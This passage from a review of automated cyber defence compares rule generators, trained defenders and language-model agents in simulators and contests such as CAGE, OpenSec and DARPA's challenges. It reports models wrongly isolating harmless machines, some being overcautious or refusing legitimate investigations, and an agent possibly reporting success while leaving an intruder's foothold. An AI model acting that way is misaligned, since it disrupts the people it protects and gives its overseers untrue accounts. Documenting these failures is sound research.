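Software can shorten the delay while leaving decisions to fixed rules. Shoaib and colleagues built Encore, a program that reads public attack code without running it and writes detection rules from it in a median of 0.8 seconds. Encore's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. Most of these detections came from rules that flag any request to the vulnerable page. Those rules raised 9,113 alerts over 27,081 harmless requests, so they are suitable for a person searching for intruders but too noisy to trigger containment. The rules that looked for the attack's own content or its effects on the server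 raised no alerts on the harmless requests, but they detected attacks on only 12 flaws.

The researchers gave the same attack code to two general models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to write rules. Claude Opus 5's rules found 32 of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra's found 31. The models' rules also more often mistook an attack on one flaw for an attack on another. Each model had one attempt per flaw and no tools, so an agent that could test its rules might do better. Encore can't help against a true zero-day, because it needs public attack code.

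### Why a trained defender is tied to its network

A trained defender doesn't rely on a list of known attacks that can go out of date, but its weakness is that it learns the details of one network. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that each machine usually has fixed places in the list of numbers the defender observes, and that the neural network that computes the policy has one output for each action on each machine. With 13 machines and ten actions per machine, the neural network has 130 outputs. Adding a fourteenth machine raises this to 140, so the owner has to rebuild and retrain the defender.

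Keeping the number of machines constant doesn't solve the problem. If the file server is always seventh on the list during training, the neural network learns to respond drastically to alerts in that position. If the receptionist's laptop later takes seventh place, the defender will treat it as a file server.

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of failure by changing only the network addresses. Each attacking agent started on an office computer in a simulated company and had 100 steps to find a server, break in and send its data out. The agents trained on five versions of the network and then faced a sixth with the same machines, services and firewall rules but new addresses.

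One trained agent won every game on the five familiar versions and none on the sixth. It read descriptions of the network through a language encoder, which turns text into numbers. The encoder gave very different numbers to situations that differed only in their addresses, so the agent didn't recognise them. Hiding the addresses was evidently not enough to make a policy transfer. Two simpler agents that never saw the addresses won 25% and 35% of games when they trained and played on the same version, but only 2% to 3% on the new one. An agent that moved at random won 6%.

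An agent that replaced each address with a description of the machine, such as "a host with a remote-login service", won 66% of its games on the new version. Another agent, which could practise on the new network before its test, won 40%. An agent built on the language model gpt-oss-120b won 95% without any training on the game, and 12 of its 13 losses came from getting stuck on invalid commands.

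The percentages don't apply to defence, because an attacker has to discover the network as it goes and fails if one step in a long sequence fails, whereas a defender usually starts with an inventory and can limit damage even after a mistake. But trained defenders are exposed to the same underlying problem, since they read networks through the same sorts of lists and encodings. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a close defensive equivalent. They took a defender that had scored −57 on the network it was trained on (zero is perfect) and changed only the order in which the simulator listed the machines. Its score fell to −1,951, close to the score of about −1,999 from choosing actions at random.

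### Teaching a defender the shape of the network

King and colleagues' remedy is to describe the network as a graph, in which each machine is a point and each line joins two machines that can communicate. The defender starts with a short set of numbers for every machine, such as its alerts and services. It then updates each machine's numbers using those of its neighbours:

*h*ᵢ′ = σ(*W m*ᵢ + *b*)

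Here *m*ᵢ is a weighted average of the numbers for machine *i* and its neighbours, *W* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two rounds, each machine's numbers reflect everything within two connections of it. A small neural network then gives each action *a* on machine *i* a score *s*(*i*, *a*), and the defender picks that action with probability

π(*i*, *a*) = exp *s*(*i*, *a*) / Σ exp *s*(*j*, *c*),

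where the sum covers every action *c* on every machine *j*. The learned values are the same for all machines, so reordering the machines changes nothing, and a new machine only adds terms to the sum. A more elaborate version, the attention model, gives each machine a summary of the whole network as well, because trouble may be more than two connections away.

The researchers trained each defender on one random network and tested it on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker compromised no machines.

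| Defender | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of machines | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph flattened into a fixed list | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Attention model | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The attention model trained on 40 machines stayed near-perfect on networks of up to 50, but its scores declined as the networks grew towards 100. King and colleagues also used a 13-machine network from the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests for trained defenders. Reordering the machines there changed the graph-based defenders' scores by less than 2%. Their generality somewhat reduced their performance on the unaltered network, where the attention model scored −60 and the best specialist from the contest scored −55. Both graph-based defenders also struggled when the researchers added eight user machines at once.

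The same specialist did far worse against an unfamiliar attacker. When King and colleagues made the contest's attackers skip about half their turns, the specialist's losses grew roughly twentyfold in the worst case. It had learned a separate policy for each of the two original attackers, and it misidentified one slowed attacker as the other. A defender that King and colleagues trained on the graph did as well as before or better. The slowed attackers used no new methods, so this is a mild test of unfamiliarity.

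Dudman and Bull changed the action set as well. Their system compresses the graph into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network, and the learned policy chooses among five options, such as "re-image the most compromised host" or "do nothing". Ordinary code then uses the alerts to identify that host. An owner can read the whole list of options, which makes this defender easier to predict than one with hundreds of numbered outputs.

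They tested it in the fourth CAGE Challenge, where five defenders each protect part of a military network. Four of the parts have up to 16 machines each, and the fifth has up to 48. Compared with doing nothing, five standard trained defenders cut losses by 58%. Five of the new defenders did equally well, and copies of a single new defender in all five places cut losses by 69%. The new defenders acted only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard ones, so they had fewer chances to take a wrongful action. But the single defender had trained on the same parts of the network that it later protected, so the test shows that one policy can handle parts of different sizes, but not how well it would do on another organisation's network.

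Handwritten rules are still competitive here. King and colleagues entered a graph-based defender that didn't rely on handwritten strategies in the same contest, and it finished fifth, behind four entries that did.

Graphs help a trained defender with an unfamiliar network, but it may still miss an unfamiliar attack. Dudman and Bull's defender relies on an intrusion detection system to report malicious processes and connections on each machine. If the detector has no rule that matches the intruder's activity, the network looks healthy to the defender. The defender can tolerate some missed alerts, since the contest's detector was designed to produce both misses and false alarms, but it was not trained to investigate a machine that looks normal, which a general agent might do.

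### Detection scores and false alarms

Commercial endpoint tools score far better than these results suggest. JStories' *independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports a test by AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that evaluates security products. The laboratory ran 400 real-world cases it had collected between March and June 2026, and the three best products stopped 99.8% of them. Endpoint tools can monitor more than Snort can, including what a program does after it starts. But a laboratory can only collect attacks that somebody has already noticed. None of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business software, but that is little evidence of how they would treat obscure programs, such as an old label-printing program in a warehouse.

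Perfect scores can rest on very few attacks. Mitchell (2025), in *CrowdStrike hits 100% in latest MITRE ATT&CK tests*, reported that CrowdStrike's product detected everything in an evaluation by the research organisation MITRE, with no false positives. MITRE had modelled the attacks on two known groups. Sophos, another security company, detected all 90 steps in the attacks, but according to a footnote in its announcement, it did so in the "Configuration Change" run, which lets a company adjust its product and try again. The steps aren't independent attacks. If the real sample is two independent campaigns, a tool that catches only 22% of such campaigns would still catch both about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

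A low score can be equally hard to interpret. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends measuring how much of an attack appears in the logs before measuring how much of it the tool detects. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether the tool missed the attack steps or the logs never recorded them. If half of an attack's steps leave no record, a tool that catches 80% of the rest scores 40%. Even a better rule or a general agent couldn't score above 50% using the same logs.

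A company could quickly improve its recall of unfamiliar attacks by switching on all its generic rules, but this would also produce more false positives, which matter more because real attacks are rare. In logs of harmless activity on five simulated office computers, Shoaib and colleagues found that Splunk's rules for specific flaws raised no alerts, while 19 of its generic rules raised 489. The logs cover about 207 machine-hours, so this is roughly 57 false positives per machine per day. If a playbook isolated a machine after each alert, a company with 500 similar computers would face about 28,000 wrongful isolations a day.

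## Simulated defence: general agents against trained ones, and against misleading evidence

A trained defender can fail on a new network because it has learned the details of the one it trained on. A general agent has had no such training, so it might do better on an unfamiliar network, or it might do worse on every network. Simulators let researchers put each kind of defender in charge of the same network, run the same attack and compare the damage.

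### Early contests

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, ran what they describe as the first study of language models as a team of network defenders. They used the simulator from the fourth CAGE Challenge, in which five defenders protect a network while simulated staff try to work on it. The team loses points when staff can't use a service, whether an attacker disabled it or a defender took a machine offline to restore it.

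At each step, a program gave every defender a short text with the result of its last action, any suspicious events in its part of the network, and coded messages from the other defenders. The language model replied with one action and a reason for it. The main comparison was between a team of five defenders, all controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and a team based on KEEP, a graph-based trained defender that had been among the contest's best entries.

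The trained team averaged −493 points across several scripted attackers, and the GPT-4o-mini team averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models scored worse than having no defenders at all. They were also about 104 times slower, taking 78 minutes to do what the trained team did in 45 seconds. This slowness matters less than the ratio suggests, because with five defenders and 500 steps per game, each decision took only one or two seconds. That is short even compared with the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded, although a real investigation needs many such decisions.

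The contest favoured the trained team in ways that Castro and colleagues mostly acknowledge. KEEP had been trained on the score used in the contest. The language models' prompt did not mention a score or a game, because the researchers wanted to see how the models would reason about a realistic incident. The prompt also warned that restoring a machine disrupts its users. The researchers suspect that this warning made the models less likely to restore machines. The model they studied most closely, o3-mini, avoided restoring them and kept deploying decoys instead. It also made plain errors, such as attributing one defender's message to another.

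The teams' scores were more than 2,000 points apart, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain even though each team played only two games per attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the simulator, reports a standard error of about 6 points for KEEP's average over 100 games. With the same spread, a two-game average would have a standard error of about 45 points.

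The audit also found that the simulator silently discards any action ordered while a defender is still busy with another, and deducts a point for a discarded restore just as for a real one. KEEP's software checks whether each defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost about 100 more points per game. Castro's language models could see that an action was in progress, but their prompt didn't offer the option of waiting, so any order they gave then was wasted. Rice and colleagues traced losses of up to a few hundred points per game to badly timed orders, which would explain only a small part of the gap.

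Rice and colleagues also found that two leading trained defenders did much worse against a new attacker, which weakens the case for the trained team. In Castro's test, changing the attacker had made little difference to KEEP. The attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote takes full control of machines sooner and keeps returning to them to do damage. Against it, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and the other defender's rose from 136 to 843. The new attacker used the same actions as the standard one and differed only in how often it chose each and which machines it preferred.

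### Giving the agent something readable

Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026), in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, ran a much larger test on the 13-machine network from the second CAGE Challenge. They tried six language models in 12 designs, over 3,475 games of 30 steps each. The defender could monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove a malicious process, restore a machine or place a decoy. A perfect score is zero. A defender that does nothing scores about −219, a simple set of handwritten rules −59, and the best trained defender −3.5.

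The researchers first gave the models the simulator's raw output, a long list of processes and connections on each machine. Three of the six models scored below −214, hardly better than no defence. The researchers then added a summary from an ordinary program, which recorded how each machine looked at the start and listed the machines that had changed, along with what the defender had already done to them. This cut one Llama model's average loss from 215 to 51, with no change to the model or its available actions.

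The best design divided the work among three copies of a model. One assessed a single machine, another ranked up to three possible actions, and a third, the planner, made the final choice. With the newer of two Gemini models, it averaged −16.1, which is far better than the handwritten rules but still more than four times the loss of the best trained defender.

Asking all three copies to criticise their own answers made the results worse for every model, and more than tripled one model's losses. In a game that Bogdanov and colleagues examined, the copy that ranked actions recommended watching a suspicious machine instead of restoring it, and the planner accepted the recommendation. One step later the machine was running unknown processes, and the planner had to restore it. The researchers think caution builds up along the chain because each copy's self-criticism adds qualifications that the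 next copy can't distinguish from real warnings.

A score of −16.1 is more impressive than it looks, because the models were given only a one-sentence role description and a list of actions, with no information about the network's layout or the attacker's behaviour. Their training data may, however, have included material about the contest. The trained defenders had trained on this network, and King and colleagues describe the contest's top entries as brittle and overfitted to it. Bogdanov's test can't show how much that matters, because its network is fixed and its attacker follows a script whatever the defender does.

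*Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware*, from the telecoms company Orange, sets out a test of several language models against a trained baseline in CybORG++, with different attackers and network layouts. The prompting strategies also vary and, as the title indicates, range from giving a model no examples to telling it about the reward, which Castro and colleagues withheld. Orange has published the code, prompts and logs, so other researchers can rerun the comparison with newer models.

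### A planner and an executor

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports the best result so far for a general model. The tests used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An earlier study in the same simulator, *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), used a language model only to suggest rewards for training. The attacker starts on a random machine, scans the network, moves to other machines, gains higher privileges and finally disrupts a server.

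Two programs, a planner and an executor, share the defence. Every five steps, the planner picks the part of the network to concentrate on. At every step, the executor places a decoy there, isolates a machine there or does nothing. Each program can be either a trained policy or a language model with no training on the task. The researchers retrained the policies for each size of network but used the same language models for all sizes.

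The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker succeeded in disrupting a server.

| Machines | Trained planner and executor | Llama-3.3-70B planner, trained executor | Llama-3.3-70B in both jobs | Llama-3.2-3B in both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.22% | 16.45% | 0.10% | 4.45% |
| 100 | 5.10% | 3.20% | 0.05% | 5.75% |
| 1,010 | 15.20% | 9.25% | 0.00% | 14.10% |

With the large Llama model in both roles, the attacker hardly ever succeeded on any network. The trained pair got steadily worse as the network grew, even though it had trained on each network. The small Llama model did worse than the trained pair on the two smaller networks and only slightly better on the largest. Specialised training in cybersecurity didn't guarantee success either. One such model, with 70 billion parameters, let the attacker succeed in 0.05% of steps on the smallest network but 11.60% on the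 largest.

Replacing only the planner helped much less, and on the smallest network it made the damage 13 times worse. On the largest network, three quite different language models gave identical results as planners, to two decimal places on every measure. This suggests that the trained executor behaved much the same whichever model chose the area. A company that used a language model for strategy and left individual actions to an existing trained defender might therefore gain very little.

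The 0% is less secure than it looks. The attacker follows a script. The researchers used one random seed and ran 20 games per configuration, and an attacker that succeeds in 14% of games would still have about a one in 20 chance of failing in all 20. They also didn't try to match the amount of training or computing behind the two kinds of defender, and their trained pair wasn't one of the graph-based designs that carry over better between networks, so it may have been easy to beat.

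The three measures that Doppalapudi and colleagues report also don't count the harmless machines a defender isolated. The trained pair had a reason to avoid isolating them, because the simulator deducted 10 points each time a policy did so during training. The language models never trained under that penalty. On the smallest network, an executor could isolate all 15 machines in its first 15 steps and get an excellent score. Nothing indicates that the Llama model did this, but the published figures can't rule it out.

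The model could choose from only three known actions, one of which was to do nothing, so this is not quite a test of the general agent that worries advocates of bounded software. The result supports using a general model's judgement within narrow limits, but not giving the model a command line.

### The right target and the wrong ones

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) uses wrongful actions as its main measure. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to copy it out. The defending model has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset user accounts and submit a report. Barnes scored containment by what the models did and ignored what they wrote about it.

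Four models each handled 40 incidents. All of them identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless. Barnes defines the false positive rate as the share of incidents with at least one wrongful action, so it isn't comparable with a detector's false positive rate.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrongful action | Wrongful action, as a share of incidents with containment |
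|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most restrained of the four and partly calibrated. But when Claude did contain something, it made a wrongful move about as often as DeepSeek did (last column, derived from the other two). Its overall rate of wrongful moves is lower mostly because it contained nothing in 37.5% of incidents, even though an attack was under way.

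OpenSec's scoring gives a model a point for each correct containment and deducts half a point for each wrongful one, up to a limit for each type of action, but it doesn't penalise failing to contain the attacker. Barnes chose this to measure whether models act correctly before measuring whether they act enough. A model could therefore get a perfect record on wrongful actions by never acting. Because the penalties are limited, a model that isolates everything can also score well. GPT-5.2 had the most incidents with a wrongful action and still scored higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Barnes trained a small model on these rewards, it still took a wrongful action in 70% of incidents.

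The results look different when counted by action instead of by incident. All four models took roughly 0.43 wrongful actions for each correct one, so about 70% of their containments were right. Under the earlier threshold rule, a system with that accuracy should act if a mistake does less than about 2.3 times the harm that a correct action prevents. The laptop and the server in the earlier examples both meet that condition.

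Every OpenSec incident contains a real attack, but most alerts on a live network are false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests an agent on both, using 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, which is within the 70% to 80% range for human analysts. Suppose this agent reviewed the 118 daily alerts from Axelsson's imaginary office, of which 18 are real. It would confirm about 17 of the real alerts and 27 of the false ones, so about 40% of the alerts it confirmed would be real. That is well above the 15% before review, but below the 50% needed to isolate the server.

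The models in OpenSec often skipped investigation, which was supposed to be the general agent's advantage. Between 37.5% and 54.2% of their containments came after they had looked at trustworthy evidence about the machine, domain or account concerned. GPT-5.2 typically took its first containment action at step 4 of 15, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at step 10 or 11. Misleading text that attackers plant in logs and emails also influenced some of the models' actions.

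Newer models weren't necessarily more careful. When the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), added Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in February, the highest rate of incidents with a wrongful action rose from 82.5% to 97.5%. The leaderboard's settings may have worsened some models' results, because they limited each reply to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and gave the two Claude models no separate reasoning step before they answered. An agent allowed to reason at greater length might check more often before it acts.

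### Finding attacks that nobody has pointed out

OpenSec's models had alerts and emails to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave its models only a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows event log records. The models had to write queries to find the malicious events and report the exact time of each. The attacks came from recordings of 105 real attack procedures, which the researchers combined into 26 campaigns.

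The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly reported only 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found every event in any campaign. The researchers set a pass mark of half the events in each of 13 categories of attacker behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in five categories, and the other four models didn't reach it in any.

A later round included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2, and again no model passed. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was still the best, with an average of 46%. That figure is apparently an average across categories, which would explain why it is so much higher than 3.8%. A model that finds most of the events in several small categories can have a high average but still score very low overall if it finds few in a very large category. Claude Opus 4.6 also found three times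 as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, at 100 times the cost.

One solid sign of credential theft may be enough for a defender to isolate a machine, so a model that reports 4% of the events in a campaign could still stop it. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the reported events would be enough to do that. It also can't test whether general agents find attacks that rules miss, because the researchers derived the correct answers from Sigma rules, the public log searches described earlier. A narrow tool running those rules would in effect start with the answers. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for security work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models are not enough.

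Newer models do very well when they are given the right questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public investigation exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The models could search the logs, and they got a hint and another try after a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

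The exercise dates from 2017, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues checked by asking the models the same questions without giving them any logs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol still got about half the points, but Claude Fable 5 got only 15%. Fable's high score therefore seems to reflect skill at investigation, while much of the other two models' scores may come from memory. Fable also needed only about three tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used nearly 50 and scored lower.

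Two smaller findings are relevant to whether to let such models act alone. Unlike a playbook, which never refuses, Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in five of its 93 attempts, presumably because safeguards against misuse misclassified an investigation as an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in one set of runs and 78.8% in a later set, after OpenAI changed the account's verification status. The researchers don't attribute the drop to any single cause, but an owner who relies on a commercial model should expect its behaviour to change without warning.

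In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to an analyst's job. They attacked ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to work out what had happened and write a plan for cleaning up. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4%, but no model found and fixed everything on even one server.

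The models reliably explained problems that an alert had already exposed. They were weaker at searching the disk for traces that had triggered no alert, and on average they found only 58.8% of the ways the attacker could get back in. Their plans were worse than their investigations, and they tended to make only the obvious first repair. On a live network, such an agent might remove the intruder's program and report success, but leave a hidden scheduled task that reinstalls it.

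None of these tests includes the Astra models that compromised the AI Security Institute's hardest range. Models that can map a hardened network as attackers may well also be better at finding intruders than the ones tested, so the scores for raw logs in particular could already be out of date.

### Why the results conflict

A general model kept the attacker's success rate near zero in Cyberwheel, yet the best one in the Cyber Defense Benchmark missed 96% of malicious events. Most of this difference probably comes from the evidence the models received. In Cyberwheel, the executor could see the current and past alerts for each machine and an estimate, from zero to six, of how far the attack had progressed there. Other software had already detected the malicious activity, so the model only had to decide what to do, whereas in the Cyber Defense Benchmark it had to detect the activity itself.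 Bogdanov and colleagues provide the best support for this explanation, because changing only what the models could read turned a useless defender into a fairly good one.

Clean evidence also makes any defender look more precise than it would be on a busy network. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran simple rule-based defenders on a simulated ransomware attack with five malicious events, and the defenders caught all five every time. The researchers then added legitimate activity that looked similar, such as an administrator's script. Precision fell from 100% to 62% with three such events and to 29% with 12, although the defenders had not changed. A simulator with few such events can't show how often a defender would act wrongly on a busy network.

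In the simulations where general agents do best, they depend on alerts from narrow detectors to decide where to look, just as Dudman and Bull's trained defender does. This weakens the argument that general agents stop what narrow tools miss. An agent could investigate without an alert, but the models in SecRespond were weak on silent intrusions. The simulations support the smaller claim that a capable model can choose well among a few responses on a network where it has never trained.

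The results also conflict partly because the tests score disruption differently. Cyberwheel's published measures do not count wrongful isolation, while OpenSec's main measure counts little else. A defender that isolated every slightly suspicious machine could therefore rank first in Cyberwheel and last in OpenSec. The CAGE simulators deduct points for both disruption and compromise, which makes them the fairest of these tests in principle, and trained defenders still scored better in them.

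Instructions seem to matter as much as scoring. Castro's prompt stressed that restoring a machine would disrupt its users, and the model was too cautious. OpenSec's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, and most of the models were too quick to act. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, an owner can adjust a general agent's restraint by rewriting a paragraph, which is much easier than retraining a policy, but a careless edit could also do damage.

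The size of the action set explains less than one might expect. Cyberwheel's executor could isolate machines or place decoys, and OpenSec's models could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. Short lists like these limit the kinds of mistake an agent can make, but don't stop it from choosing the wrong machine. Making each decision smaller does seem to help. Cyberwheel's executor considered one part of the network at a time, and Bogdanov's best design gave the planner no more than three ranked suggestions.

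The attackers in these tests were also too simple to show whether general or trained agents defend better. In Cyberwheel and the CAGE simulators, attackers follow scripts or fixed probabilities, and in the log-based tests they are recordings. OpenSec uses a language model as its attacker but restricts it to a fixed sequence of stages. None of these attackers can notice that a defender always isolates the machine with the most prominent alert and then trigger a similar alert on another machine. Rice and colleagues increased the trained defenders' losses sixfold just by changing an attacker's preferences, but nobody has run that attacker against a general agent.

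In Cyberwheel and CAGE, the simulated attackers also wait while the defender decides, so a model that thinks for two minutes is penalised no more for the delay than a policy that answers in milliseconds. OpenSec limits the number of steps but doesn't time them. A two-minute delay is acceptable against an intruder who takes 29 minutes to move on, but against the fastest intruders, a general agent could make the same good decision as in the simulator and still be too late.

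## Competitions in which machines defend software

Simulated attackers mostly follow scripts, and some simulators ignore the harm a defender does to its own network. A contest can fix both problems because the opponents are trying to win and the organisers can deduct points from a team that breaks what it is protecting. The machines in these contests mostly defend programs rather than whole networks, usually by installing patches, which change a program to remove a flaw. Like containment, a patch can stop an attack, but it can also break something that was working.

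### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final. Each finalist built a system that found flaws, attacked opponents and repaired its own programs without human help. None of the systems used a language model, so all seven were narrow tools, though elaborate ones. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records that the final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

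*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the game worked. The organisers gave every system identical copies of the same programs, with about 15 in play at a time. In each round, a system could submit an exploit for a program (an input that takes advantage of a flaw) to use against opponents, a patched version of its own copy, or a rule for filtering the program's network traffic. Exploits took effect in the next round and patches the round after that. Each patch took the program offline for one round, during which opponents could download the new version and look for a way around the patch.

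A system's score for each program in each round was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system's own exploit worked against more opponents. A program that no longer ran therefore earned nothing, however secure it was, while one that worked perfectly still earned 100 points if an opponent broke into it.

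### When a patch was worth its cost

Suppose a program is in play for *n* rounds, and opponents would exploit the unpatched version in a share *q* of them. A patch that stops every exploit costs one round offline and leaves a fraction *a* of full availability. Without bonuses for attacking, the unpatched program earns *n*(200 − 100*q*) points and the patched one earns 200*a*(*n* − 1). Patching pays when

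*q* > 2(1 − *a*) + 2*a*/*n*.

These quantities can be estimated from the scores that fuzyll (2016) extracted from DARPA's data in *the only winning move*. The average program was in play for about 17 rounds, and a working exploit existed about 18% of the time. A flawless patch was worth installing if *q* was above 12%, but one that reduced availability by 5% was worth installing only if *q* was above 21%. At the average rate of attack, therefore, only the flawless patch was worth installing.

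*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how the winner, Mayhem, tested its own defences. Brumley co-founded ForAllSecure, the company that entered Mayhem. As soon as Mayhem received a program, it generated tests that captured the program's normal behaviour. It then made several alternative versions, some with general protections that work whether or not anyone has found a flaw, and others that also had patches for particular flaws. Mayhem replayed the tests on each version to measure any loss of function or speed. If a patch added more than about 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless there were signs of an attack on that program.

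Mayhem patched only 10 programs, by Team Shellphish's count. It also did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, which fuzyll attributes to the system taking too long to receive data. It still won, with 270,042 points, because a working program that nobody exploited earned 200 points a round even if the system took no action.

Team Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, patched almost every program. The team had expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the programs. Earlier tests had suggested that fewer than 2% of its patches would break a program or slow it too much, so the team chose not to test them during the final. Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches (22%), ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down. The system lost about 17,000 points from time offline after submitting patches.

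Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452 points. Its developers, Team Shellphish, later calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking the same program on opponents' systems. Both Team Shellphish and fuzyll estimated that a system that did nothing would also have come third. These estimates may overstate how well an idle system would have done, since fuzyll notes that some exploits could have failed against patched opponents but worked against a system with no patches.

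Mechanical Phish's worst moment came from a fixed rule that restored the original program whenever a patched version's measured performance fell below a threshold. After the system patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply, so it followed the rule and withdrew every patch. In the next round it scored 1,048 points, while Mayhem scored 2,897. Team Shellphish blames interference between the organisers' measurements of different programs, and two other teams reported similar trouble.

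Rubeus, another finalist, faced a similar choice when one of its patches used so much computing power that it slowed the other services. Rubeus removed the patch and stayed vulnerable, Computerworld reported.

### Against human teams

According to DARPA (2016), Mayhem then became the first machine invited to compete in the DEF CON hacking tournament. It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, just behind the 14th team's 73,368 but far behind the winner's 113,555. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

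Mayhem was better at precise, laborious work. At one point a human team suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. The humans were better at deciding where to look and could invent new kinds of attack, whereas Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its developers had programmed it to find. Brumley also mentored the winning human team, so he had seen both sides.

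### Why nobody had to approve each patch

DARPA could allow full delegation because it controlled everything a bad patch might affect. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, which allowed them only seven kinds of request. They could send and receive data, for example, but could not save files. Many of Team Shellphish's members thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

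An air gap also separated the machines from any outside network, and no real customers used the programs. The systems could act only by submitting exploits, patches and filtering rules to the organisers, who decided when each took effect.

The action set was known only at a coarse level, because a patch could contain almost any code and nobody could have listed every possible patch in advance. The designers still knew that the worst a patch could do was lose points. A company that gives a patching system access to its payroll server has no such assurance, even if installing patches is the only action the system is allowed to take.

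### Language models beside conventional analysis

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and the organising company, so they had unusually good access but also an interest in the contest's reputation.

In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects written in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, says that the rules prohibited human interaction. Most of the flaws were artificial flaws that the organisers had planted so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

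A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also earn points for judging whether warnings from other software were right and for correctly linking its findings. Earlier answers earned more. A system that was right only half the time on a project lost just 6% of its points there. The contest was further from live defence than its predecessor in that opponents did not attack running copies of the software and systems did not have to keep a service online.

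DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which includes later corrections, reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total, or 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 11 of them with patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them with patches.

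DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task covers more than patching flaws, because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a correct judgement about a warning. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total works out at about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single team's cost per flaw could be much lower, because it would not pay for seven systems to search the same code.

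The average patch took 45 minutes, which is fast for software repair but slower than the 29-minute average breakout time CrowdStrike reported. These systems are therefore better suited to fixing flaws before an attack than to stopping an intruder who is already inside.

### What the language models added

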